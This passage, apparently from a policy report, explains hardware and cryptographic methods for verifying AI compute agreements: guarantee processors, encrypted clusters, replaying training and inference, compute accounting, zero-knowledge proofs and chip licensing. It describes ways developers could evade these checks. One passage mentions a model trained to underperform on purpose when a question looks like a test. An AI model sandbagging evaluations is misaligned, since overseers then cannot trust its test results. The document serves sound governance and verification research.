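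A record of one job is still enough for a developer to show a customer that a model was trained on licensed data, or to show a regulator that a safety test ran on the model it was selling. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. They doubt the records would withstand a sophisticated state with unrestricted physical access to the machines.

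### The guarantee processor

The FlexHEG proposal moves the checking to a dedicated guarantee processor, which shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the processor can verify claims about the chip's use and "optionally" enforce them. Whether it only verified claims or also enforced them would depend on the software the parties agreed to install.

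The main reason for a separate guarantee processor is that outsiders could inspect it. An AI chip is very complex and its design is a trade secret. A guarantee processor can be small and fairly slow, and its designers could publish everything about it without revealing how the AI chip works. It would need a reliable clock, a random number generator, hardware for signatures and a way to accept updates only when the agreed parties approve them. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be able to repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. For a Blackwell GPU, which they describe as having 192 main computing units, rechecking the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the GPU's power.

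Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. To check, the parties could physically scan randomly chosen finished processors and compare the scans with the published design. They could also build the logic on field-programmable gate arrays, chips with a uniform structure that users configure after manufacture, which may make hidden additions easier to find. Or they could install three processors from different manufacturers, give them the same inputs and accept the majority answer. No manufacturer could then falsify the result alone, although Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may create more opportunities for sabotage.

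The processor could go in several places. Building it into the AI chip would give it the best view of the work and make it hardest to remove, but this would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Existing GPUs contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, and a firmware update might convert some of them to this use, but outsiders would find them harder to audit. A plug-in device would be quicker to add but easier to deceive.

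Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data centre construction. That now looks very unlikely, since Ansari's survey found no working prototype in the spring of 2026. IFP proposes a public research programme of about three years and $30 million to demonstrate the technology, leaving full production to industry.

### Putting the processor on the data path

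A guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside the data path may receive false data. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design therefore puts a component they call an interlock on the path that data and instructions must take to reach the chip. The guarantee processor has direct access to the interlock, so it can monitor what the chip actually receives and sends. Because this design depends less on understanding or trusting the chip's internal workings, it should be easier to adapt to chips from different companies.

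The interlock also shows how chips work together. During a large training run, each chip spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and its activity alone may look much like that of a chip running a smaller job. The exchange of data between chips is better evidence that they are all contributing to one model.

The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more of the chip's data traffic it can monitor and the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over the PCIe connection that leads to the rest of the server and the wider network.

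Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, or network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, a promising place for a retrofit. Modern cards already include programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes per second. Operators can also replace the cards, as Amazon does with its own in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Amazon's Nitro system uses these cards as a security boundary between customers. Some cards can already identify themselves. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that its BlueField-3 cards carry certificates containing hashes of their hardware configuration and firmware.

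NVLink traffic stays inside the server or rack and does not pass through the network card. In a server with eight GPUs, the card can monitor traffic entering and leaving the server but not traffic among the GPUs. In a rack with 72 GPUs, it misses much more of the work. A design based on network cards would therefore support claims about servers or racks better than claims about single chips. Large cloud companies would also have to replace their existing networking and encryption systems, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be possible but costly.

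### Forming an encrypted cluster

An interlock can encrypt everything that leaves its enclosure. This protects the model from theft, and it also gives the guarantee processors control over which chips can work together, because a chip without the right key cannot read the data. Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure for forming a cluster in this way:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using each device's unique ID.
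2. Each guarantee processor reads the plan and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
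6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

If a developer declares a run on 1,000 GPUs, the key exchange identifies the 1,000 devices that can read the run's data. An undeclared GPU on the same network would receive only scrambled data. The outside authority in step 3 could limit itself to verification by keeping a log of clusters, or it could enforce a size limit by withholding approval from larger ones.

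Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, which is efficient because training often involves sending the same data to many chips. But an attacker who broke into one device could read, and possibly forge, messages from every device that sends data to it. To limit forgery, senders could occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they had sent. Some network switches add up results passing through them. These switches would need their own guarantee processors because they would have to decrypt the data first.

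Encryption takes computing work, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much. The standard method, AES-256, applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. For all of an H100's NVLink traffic, this gives:

(900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 operations per byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 3%

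Encrypting the traffic would take computation equivalent to about 3 per cent of the H100's peak throughput on 8-bit integers. The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for traffic between the chip and its memory, and 0.5 per cent for traffic over PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and specialised circuits could do the job more efficiently. Most of the encryption work doesn't depend on the data, so such circuits can do it in advance and add almost no delay.

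Nvidia has since built this kind of hardware. According to replies in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at or near full speed. The slowdown from encryption is therefore no longer much of an objection to encrypted clusters. FlexHEG would also put the keys under the control of a processor that both parties can inspect.

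### Certificates from the AI chip itself

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explores an alternative that needs no separate processor. The AI chips and the processors that manage them would issue signed certificates describing their own workloads. A certificate might state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a model produced a particular text. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

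The prover would start a job by declaring whether it was training or inference and where in memory the model's weights and the data would be. System software, kept in place by secure boot, would then check the declaration by analysing the code and data as the job ran. During training, for instance, the real weights should take part in the repeated exchanges in which chips combine their results. Such checks are necessary because a prover could declare a harmless model and hide another model's weights inside innocent-looking output. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect every such disguise, and the paper lists the problem among its open research challenges.

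The software could also run a required safety test and certify the result. If the prover shouldn't see the test in advance, the verifier could run it inside a TEE and release only a pass or a fail.

A prover might still delete an inconvenient certificate. The paper proposes several remedies. The chip could count its certificates in storage that the owner cannot alter, so that a missing one would leave a gap. This works only if the owner cannot turn off secure boot, or cannot do so without leaving evidence, and many current devices allow owners to turn it off. Alternatively, each certificate could record how many chip-hours the job used, and the verifier could compare the total with the chip-hours available. If 1,000 chips ran for 30 days, 720,000 chip-hours were available, so certificates covering only 500,000 would leave 220,000 unexplained. A stricter option is a chip that loses some of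 its functions unless someone confirms receipt of its certificates.

A prover could also connect chips that issue certificates to chips that do not. The proposed defence resembles FlexHEG's encrypted cluster. Each chip would request proof from its neighbours that they were running the required software, and encryption would then maintain the connection.

Certificates and guarantee processors could support many of the same claims, but they depend on different hardware. Software on the AI chip can access code and data directly, so it can be more precise than a device that has to infer the work from traffic, but the verifier then has to trust the chip it is checking. According to the paper, current AI chips are poorly suited to this role because their designers put speed first and security functions share a processor with other tasks.

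Correcting a mistake would also be much more expensive in a GPU than in a guarantee processor on a network card. Some hardware flaws have no software fix, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the paper. If the flaw were in the processor on the network card, the owner could replace the card and keep the GPU.

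## How could claims about training and inference be checked?

A hash stops a developer from changing a record later, and a signature shows which device produced it. But a developer could commit to a false account of a training run from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that the verifier first test whether the declared work ran as described and obeyed the agreed rule, and then whether that work accounts for all use of the known chips. Finding hidden data centres requires other methods.

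### Replaying parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out the basic method for checking claims about training. During training, many chips each hold a piece of the model's weights, called a shard. At random moments, firmware briefly freezes a chip, copies its shard into the developer's storage and calculates a hash of the copy. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments must be random because the developer could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

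The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in the order the model received it, the settings, the random seed, and full copies of the weights ("checkpoints") at regular intervals. The verifier initially gets only hashes of the transcript. When an inspector finds the hash of a weight snapshot on a chip, the developer has to show which transcript produced those weights.

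Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only parts of it. For example, it might take the checkpoint from step 40,000, train for 1,000 steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the checkpoint for step 41,000. The two won't match exactly because of hardware noise, so the verifier checks whether the difference is smaller than an agreed tolerance. To protect the developer's data, the replay takes place on a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of chips that both parties accept.

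This works only if the verifier finds a snapshot from the prohibited run, so inspectors also visit randomly chosen chips, read their hashes and look for tampering. If the limit is about 10^25 FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that, the excess, spread over a year, would occupy only about 314 chips running at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections would give the same chance. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of around 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

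Forged transcripts are the harder problem, because the developer knows what really happened and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. The simplest trick is to falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights from which training started. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Requiring every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed would prevent both. Shavit found no general solution to forgery, and other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the replay test.

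*Verifying International Agreements on AI* collects defences from later work. One is to make the order of the training data verifiably random, which defeats forgeries that need a carefully arranged sequence. Another is to test each checkpoint on the data that the transcript places immediately before it. The checkpoint should do unusually well on that data, because models tend to memorise what they have just seen.

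Random replay is poor at catching a developer who joins segments from different runs, because each segment replays correctly and only the joins are false. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and one false join, 300 random replays have only a 3 per cent chance of including that join. It is better to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights.

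A developer could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data, and this code would replay perfectly. The verifier could respond by requiring that the code change weights only through a simple function of the gradients, as real training does. But these defences have had only limited experimental testing, and random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it trains.

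### Adding up FLOP without counting twice

Replay can show that a declared job is genuine, but a developer might still misdescribe how jobs relate to each other. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that reports 80 per cent of its compute as inference and 20 per cent as training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. The developer could also present successive stages of that run as unrelated projects.

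FlexHEG receipts address this by having each guarantee processor count the operations on its own chip and attach the count to whatever the chip sends out. But chips in a training run constantly send results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If B reports a single total of 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, the record will show 5,000 operations when there were only 3,000.

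Petrie and Aarne's solution is to keep a separate count for every source:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory, and receives a new session ID with a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every session ID that could have contributed and the number of operations from each.
3. The receiving processor adds any new IDs to its own log. If an ID is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
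4. The total for a result is the sum over all the IDs in its log.

In the example, A's log would contain 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, however many times they exchanged data. A log for a million sources would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large run already exchange. The total is an upper limit because it includes everything a chip did before sending the data, even work that didn't affect the result.

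A developer could reset the count by training a model halfway, exporting the weights from the cluster, and bringing them back disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore log a hash of everything that enters, so that an auditor could later confirm its origin, perhaps by checking random samples. Another option is to require evidence that the data existed several months earlier, which would slow down attempts to chain runs together. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation as long as the log kept a running total. The method may also miss work that leaves no trace in the final data, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training examples.

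### Accounting for the whole data centre

Compute accounting compares a developer's declared work with the total capacity of its chips to support a claim that the developer has *not* trained a model above some limit.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a chip actually achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform the following number of operations in 30 days (2.592 million seconds):

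10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

If the developer has declared and substantiated 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about 0.14 × 10^25 is unaccounted for. That is 13 per cent of the total, or the output of roughly 1,300 chips for the month. It is well below Europe's threshold of 10^25, but a developer that hid the same amount every month would pass the threshold in the eighth month.

The remainder might also not exist. It depends heavily on the figure for utilisation:

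| Assumed utilisation | Total for 30 days (10^25 FLOP) | Unexplained if 0.90 is declared (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| 45% | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 0.40 |

If the chips ran at 35 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for almost all of the month's computation, but at 50 per cent, nearly a third is unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. Large training runs commonly achieve around 50 per cent.

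The paper suggests counting chip-hours, which are easier to measure than operations, and assuming that the developer did its declared work efficiently. Suppose the verifier assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed over 30 days, but the developer secretly achieved 50 per cent. The developer could then finish a declared 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 24 days and use the other six for something else, while the declared work would still appear to account for all the chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to prevent this, an honest developer running at 40 per cent will appear to have a fifth of its chip-hours unaccounted for. The verifier could reduce the difference between assumed and actual efficiency by modelling the specific job and cluster, or by helping the developer reach the assumed efficiency.

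A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power consumption, but the estimate would be uncertain because energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed and the temperature. Training code also often repeats calculations because this can be quicker than fetching stored results, so the hardware may perform more operations than the model requires. The verifier could also compare each job's power pattern with the expected one, although a developer might be able to compress a job into less time while preserving its pattern.

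A developer can also cheat by inflating its declared work. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it never performed. Checking for duplicates should catch the first method, but the second is harder to detect. Compute accounting seems well suited to ruling out very large hidden runs. With current estimates of utilisation, I doubt a 10 per cent discrepancy would prove much, and an agreement would need a procedure for investigating one.

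### Replaying inference

Replay is simpler for inference than for training because there is no long history to reconstruct. The developer declares that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the verifier runs the same model on the same input and compares the results. Records of the inputs and answers could come from network taps.

The same model can give different answers to the same input. Some of this is deliberate, since chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. The rest comes mainly from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in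 which they add numbers can change with the type of chip, the software and how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model was given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different outputs.

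To reproduce an answer, the verifier needs the exact model version and input, and also several details that a normal log might omit:

| Source of variation | What to record or fix |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The random seed and the sampling settings |
| Order of additions | The hardware and software configuration; or use whole-number arithmetic, where order normally makes no difference |
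| Numerical precision and rounding | The number format and rounding rules at each stage |
| Models that route text to different internal "experts" depending on other users' requests | The full batch of requests the chip processed together |
| Rare hardware faults | Nothing in advance; repeat any calculation with a large discrepancy |

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates the remaining noise. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The usual sampling software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers and find the token it would have picked. When the provider's token is different, the verifier measures how far that token's total fell below the highest. A small gap suggests rounding, while repeated large gaps suggest a different model or different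 settings.

In experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a cheaper, lower-precision copy. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in the sampling settings when the provider and verifier used different types of GPU. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once, often at three to five times the throughput.

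The seed also helps verifiers check that a model wrote the text attributed to it. Some methods record fingerprints of the model's internal state instead. With these methods, a provider could write any text, feed it through the approved model and record valid fingerprints, which would show only that the model had processed the text.

Replay also requires somebody to store users' requests, which may conflict with privacy law and with the option some AI companies give customers to have no data kept. Unless the model is public, the verifier also needs a trusted cluster or something similar to run the model without seeing its weights.

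### How many records need checking?

A verifier can't replay every answer, but random checks can limit how many false records there are likely to be. If a share q of the records is false, the chance that n independent random checks all come back clean is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is consistent with n clean checks at 95 per cent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

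This is 9.5 per cent after 30 clean checks, about 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion answers as about a million. Shavit's calculation for chip inspections has the same form, but also allows for the chance that a chip saved no snapshot in the relevant period.

The formula makes strong assumptions. The developer must commit to its records before learning which ones the verifier will pick, and the verifier must select them at random from a complete list. Jobs missing from the list cannot be selected, so sampling also needs compute accounting. Each check must also detect every false record it examines. If a check catches only half of them, 300 clean checks put the upper bound on the false share at about 2 per cent.

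It also matters whether the share is of jobs or of chip-hours. One large training job might use more compute than a million chatbot answers, so a sample that gives every job an equal chance would probably miss it. Sampling by chip-hour would avoid this. Even then, 1 per cent of the example data centre is 100 chips, or about 10^23 FLOP a month. That amount may be tolerable if the rule concerns frontier training, but not if a single prohibited answer could do serious harm.

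### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires a place where both parties agree to put the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this need. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs a calculation, and produces a proof that those weights gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The slow step is producing the proof. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to generate the commitment. At one proof per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove. That estimate may be too high, since a proof could in principle cover one pass over the finished answer, but even 13 minutes per answer is far too slow for routine use.

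Developers can produce evidence faster if verifiers accept some loss of certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier picks one value in the output, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, moves to one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. The method is good at detecting when a substantially different model has been substituted. Its resistance to cleverer forgeries is supported by experiments and a conjecture, and it is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees some of the values.

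Proving training is harder, because every step involves a forward pass through the model, a backward pass and a weight update. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves training steps for a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Proving a single step took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and generating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 249 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 steps would take almost three days, and a frontier run involves far more steps on a much larger model.

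*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a finished model's score instead of its training, despite the words "proof of training" in the title. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking takes less than half a second. The proof is useful evidence about what the model can do, but it would not help with a limit on training compute, because a model with any training history could receive a valid proof of its score.

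*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, does aim to cover the history of a frontier run. It cites an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times to training, and proposes proving only random samples instead. The developer would commit to the data, the design and the starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. A network tap would independently record hashes of the traffic between servers. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that sampled calculations matched both sets of hashes.

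They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs. Most of the increase comes from forcing GPUs to produce identical results each time, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The full system does not exist yet, and they expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. It would initially exclude reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, both of which are increasingly important at the frontier. I think the approach is promising, but a government that needed verification in the next year or two would have to rely on replay.

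### Testing a model in private

Many rules would concern what a model can do, so a verifier may want to test the model directly. But the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the verifier doesn't want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could then train the model to pass.

Liang and colleagues address the second concern by requiring the developer to commit to the model before seeing the questions. The developer does see them eventually, so the tester would need new ones for the next test. A test inside a TEE would keep both the model and the questions secret, and Petrie and colleagues note that a prototype already exists using current confidential computing. In either case, the verifier must also check that the tested model is the one in use. It can do this by replaying later answers against the commitment from the test, so that a developer can't submit a safe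 model for testing and offer customers another.

Neither method helps if the developer has trained the model to do badly on purpose, for instance by not showing a dangerous ability whenever a question looks like a test. Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem. Training records might show whether this happened, but they would also be difficult to check without exposing the developer's methods.

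### What computation does not reveal

All of these methods are much more informative about which calculation took place than about its purpose. Training a model to design medicines and training one to design toxins can involve the same operations on the same hardware and differ only in the data. A verifier with access to the data can learn more, but a developer could disguise the data, for instance by encoding biological sequences in an unfamiliar way. Some claims are also too vague for a device to check. A guarantee processor can compare a FLOP count with a limit, but it could not check the claim "this model is safe" without a precise technical definition of "safe".

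Developers can also divide a system into parts. Several models that are each below a threshold might work together as one product, or a large model might generate the training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that generating training data and similar methods can use a lot of compute and improve capabilities, but that regulations often leave them out of the total. FlexHEG receipts could trace the larger model's contribution if its outputs came with their logs, but the rule would still have to specify whether that compute counted towards the smaller model. Developers could also pool their chips, with each contributing too few to stand out. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one, which would require many more inspections.

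Even a complete and accurate compute total is an imperfect guide to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms would gradually reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Epoch AI adds that compute was a fairly reliable guide while pre-training, the initial stage of training on a large body of data, made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, but that it has become less reliable as developers have come to rely on other methods. Lowering the threshold would make verification harder, because smaller runs need fewer chips. In Shavit's example, a limit of about 10^25 FLOP requires nearly 13 times as many inspections as one of 1.3 × 10^26.

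A rule can depend less on the total if it also uses other evidence. Shavit gives the example of a rule that would prohibit training a model beyond a set score on an agreed test if the model had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

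## How could a chip be made to refuse a workload?

The methods described so far detect a breach only after it happens, whereas enforcement stops or slows the chip. A guarantee processor could enforce a limit with little extra equipment, because a processor that can check a limit can also block the operation that would exceed it. Petrie and colleagues describe four arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides what the chip may do.

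| Form | What happens on the chip | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The device checks work against a ruleset and blocks violations | Whoever can sign changes to the ruleset, from the owner alone to a group of states |
| Binding commitments | The same, but nobody can lift the rule until a set date | The owner, once, at the start |
| Operating licences | The chip, or some of its functions, will not run without a current permission | An authority, case by case |
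| Baseline rules | Some uses remain available after a licence or ruleset expires | Whoever writes them at the outset, since later changes are difficult |

### Rules and commitments

The rules are normally the same for every device. The manufacturer would load the first ruleset at the factory, and later versions would need signatures from the parties entitled to change it. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne sketch, a device might accept an update only if four of five named states had signed it. Replacing the whole system could require a large majority, while adjusting one number within an agreed range could require a smaller one. An update could also change who has to sign the next one.

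A device can enforce only what it can check by itself. It could cap training compute or training data. It could require periodic automated safety tests and stop training if the model failed one. If a model was trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the device could also refuse to send it to a chip without a guarantee processor. But it could not enforce a ban on malicious use, because it cannot determine the purpose of a computation from the computation alone.

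The waiting period for incoming data described earlier would slow a developer who tried to exceed a compute cap by training in stages. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Rules also stop applying once a model leaves the protected hardware, so someone could then train it further on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think this extra training is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would. They suggest allowing for it by setting a cautious limit on which models can leave.

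Binding commitments use the same mechanisms, but the owner chooses the rule. The owner then cannot remove it for a fixed period, and other parties can verify that the device is bound. For example, two rival states could each accept a compute cap for a year if the other did the same. It would be hard for a device to check whether the other state had accepted the cap, so one side has to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns, each committing a few of its devices at a time. If each had 100,000 chips and committed 10,000 per turn, the side that went first would never have more than 10,000 more restricted chips than the other.

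One side might also let its commitment lapse at the end of the year while the other renewed. Both could promise to renew some time before the expiry date, so that if one didn't, the other side would have warning while the old commitment was still in force.

An owner who agrees to a rule and later regrets it has the same motive to break it as an owner who never agreed. The hardware therefore needs similar protection in both cases, including some way to disable a chip if its owner tampers with it.

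### Why a remote stop needs a permission that expires

An operating licence lets an authority stop a developer for reasons that no chip can detect, such as a failed audit or a report that the chips are stolen. The authority could require a licence for any use of the chip, only for very large training runs, or for one particular run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, would use such licences to halt work on chips already in use.

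A command telling the chip to stop may never reach it, because the owner controls what information the chip receives and could block the command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that the chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless a renewal arrives, an arrangement engineers call a deadman's switch. An owner who blocks messages therefore also blocks the renewals that keep the chip running, and cannot forge a renewal without the authority's private key.

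However, the authority has to wait for the current licence to run out. The example data centre from the previous section, with 10,000 chips, performs about 10^25 FLOP a month. If its licences lasted three months, a developer who broke the rules on the first day could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for honest owners, whose chips would also stop if a network failure held up a renewal. Petrie suggests licences that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. The signing key is another weak point. Chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of it, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences.

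Several governments could share the power to issue licences, and the number of signatures required would determine how many of them must refuse in order to block one. If each licence needs four signatures out of five, any two governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign, whereas if one signature is enough, all five must refuse. Ansari grades joint control over the start of training runs as speculative, and notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

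Baseline rules limit the damage from a refusal. When a licence lapses, the chip falls back to a short list of permitted uses instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of permitted use:

- **Work on small clusters.** The device would have to confirm that the cluster's outside connections were too slow for it to form part of a larger one.
- **Approved workloads.** An authority could sign a particular job as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or the use of a named model with its safeguards in place.

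If authorities approved the most popular models in this way, most chips used for inference could run without a licence. Developers would need one mainly to build new models.

An owner has little reason to install a stricter baseline later, so any loophole would probably stay open, and a model that an authority had approved might turn out to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne consider a baseline that reduces the chip's speed instead of restricting its uses. The authority has little power over the owner if the permitted speed is too high, and the owner has almost no protection if it is too low.

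### Licences checked by firmware

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed "offline licensing", in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance. The chip needs no internet connection, because the licence can arrive by any route. Without licences, the 10,000 chips in the example would do the work of 100 and take about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. That is too slow for frontier training, but the owner could still run small jobs.

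Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that manufacturers might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with the chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. The procedure is as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
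2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a plausible allowance and carries a valid signature.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

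Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last almost six days at two billion cycles per second. Counting clock cycles measures only how long the chip has run, so the meter works without identifying the workload, but it can't make the chip refuse one workload and accept another.

The record in step 3 prevents an owner from using the same licence repeatedly, so the chip must store it where the owner cannot erase it. Petrie suggests using the microscopic fuses that already prevent firmware rollback, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were available, licences would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it needed a licence and accept only a reply that included that number.

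Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip that it had used its old ones, so this part of enforcement depends on attestation.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The estimate was rough because the chips' detailed designs are not public. Based on Nvidia's product documents, the H100 appeared to have the most important security features, but the documents did not include the amount of free secure memory. Existing owners would still have to install the update. Petrie suggested that governments could require this by law or make it a condition of favourable treatment in future chip purchases.

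Two years later, Ansari rated hardware-enforced licensing as requiring research and development. Ansari considered a version built on existing commercial security features closer to use, but only against weaker adversaries.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Firmware licensing relies on a few checks. An attacker who bypassed them, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage while it verified a signature, might be able to repeat the attack on other chips. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip.

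Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. It keeps its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To obtain an allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The block stops performing its operation when the allowance reaches zero.

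Because a few stopped blocks would make the chip's results wrong, an attacker who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Stealing a key from the chip would not help, since the chip holds only the public key. Reusing old licences would almost never work. Even if a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block per day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit random number matched an old one would be about 1 in 10^25.

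Most of each block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates, which brings the block to roughly 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up:

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the chip

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add defences against voltage attacks and against leaks through power consumption. But blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip, so their size seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

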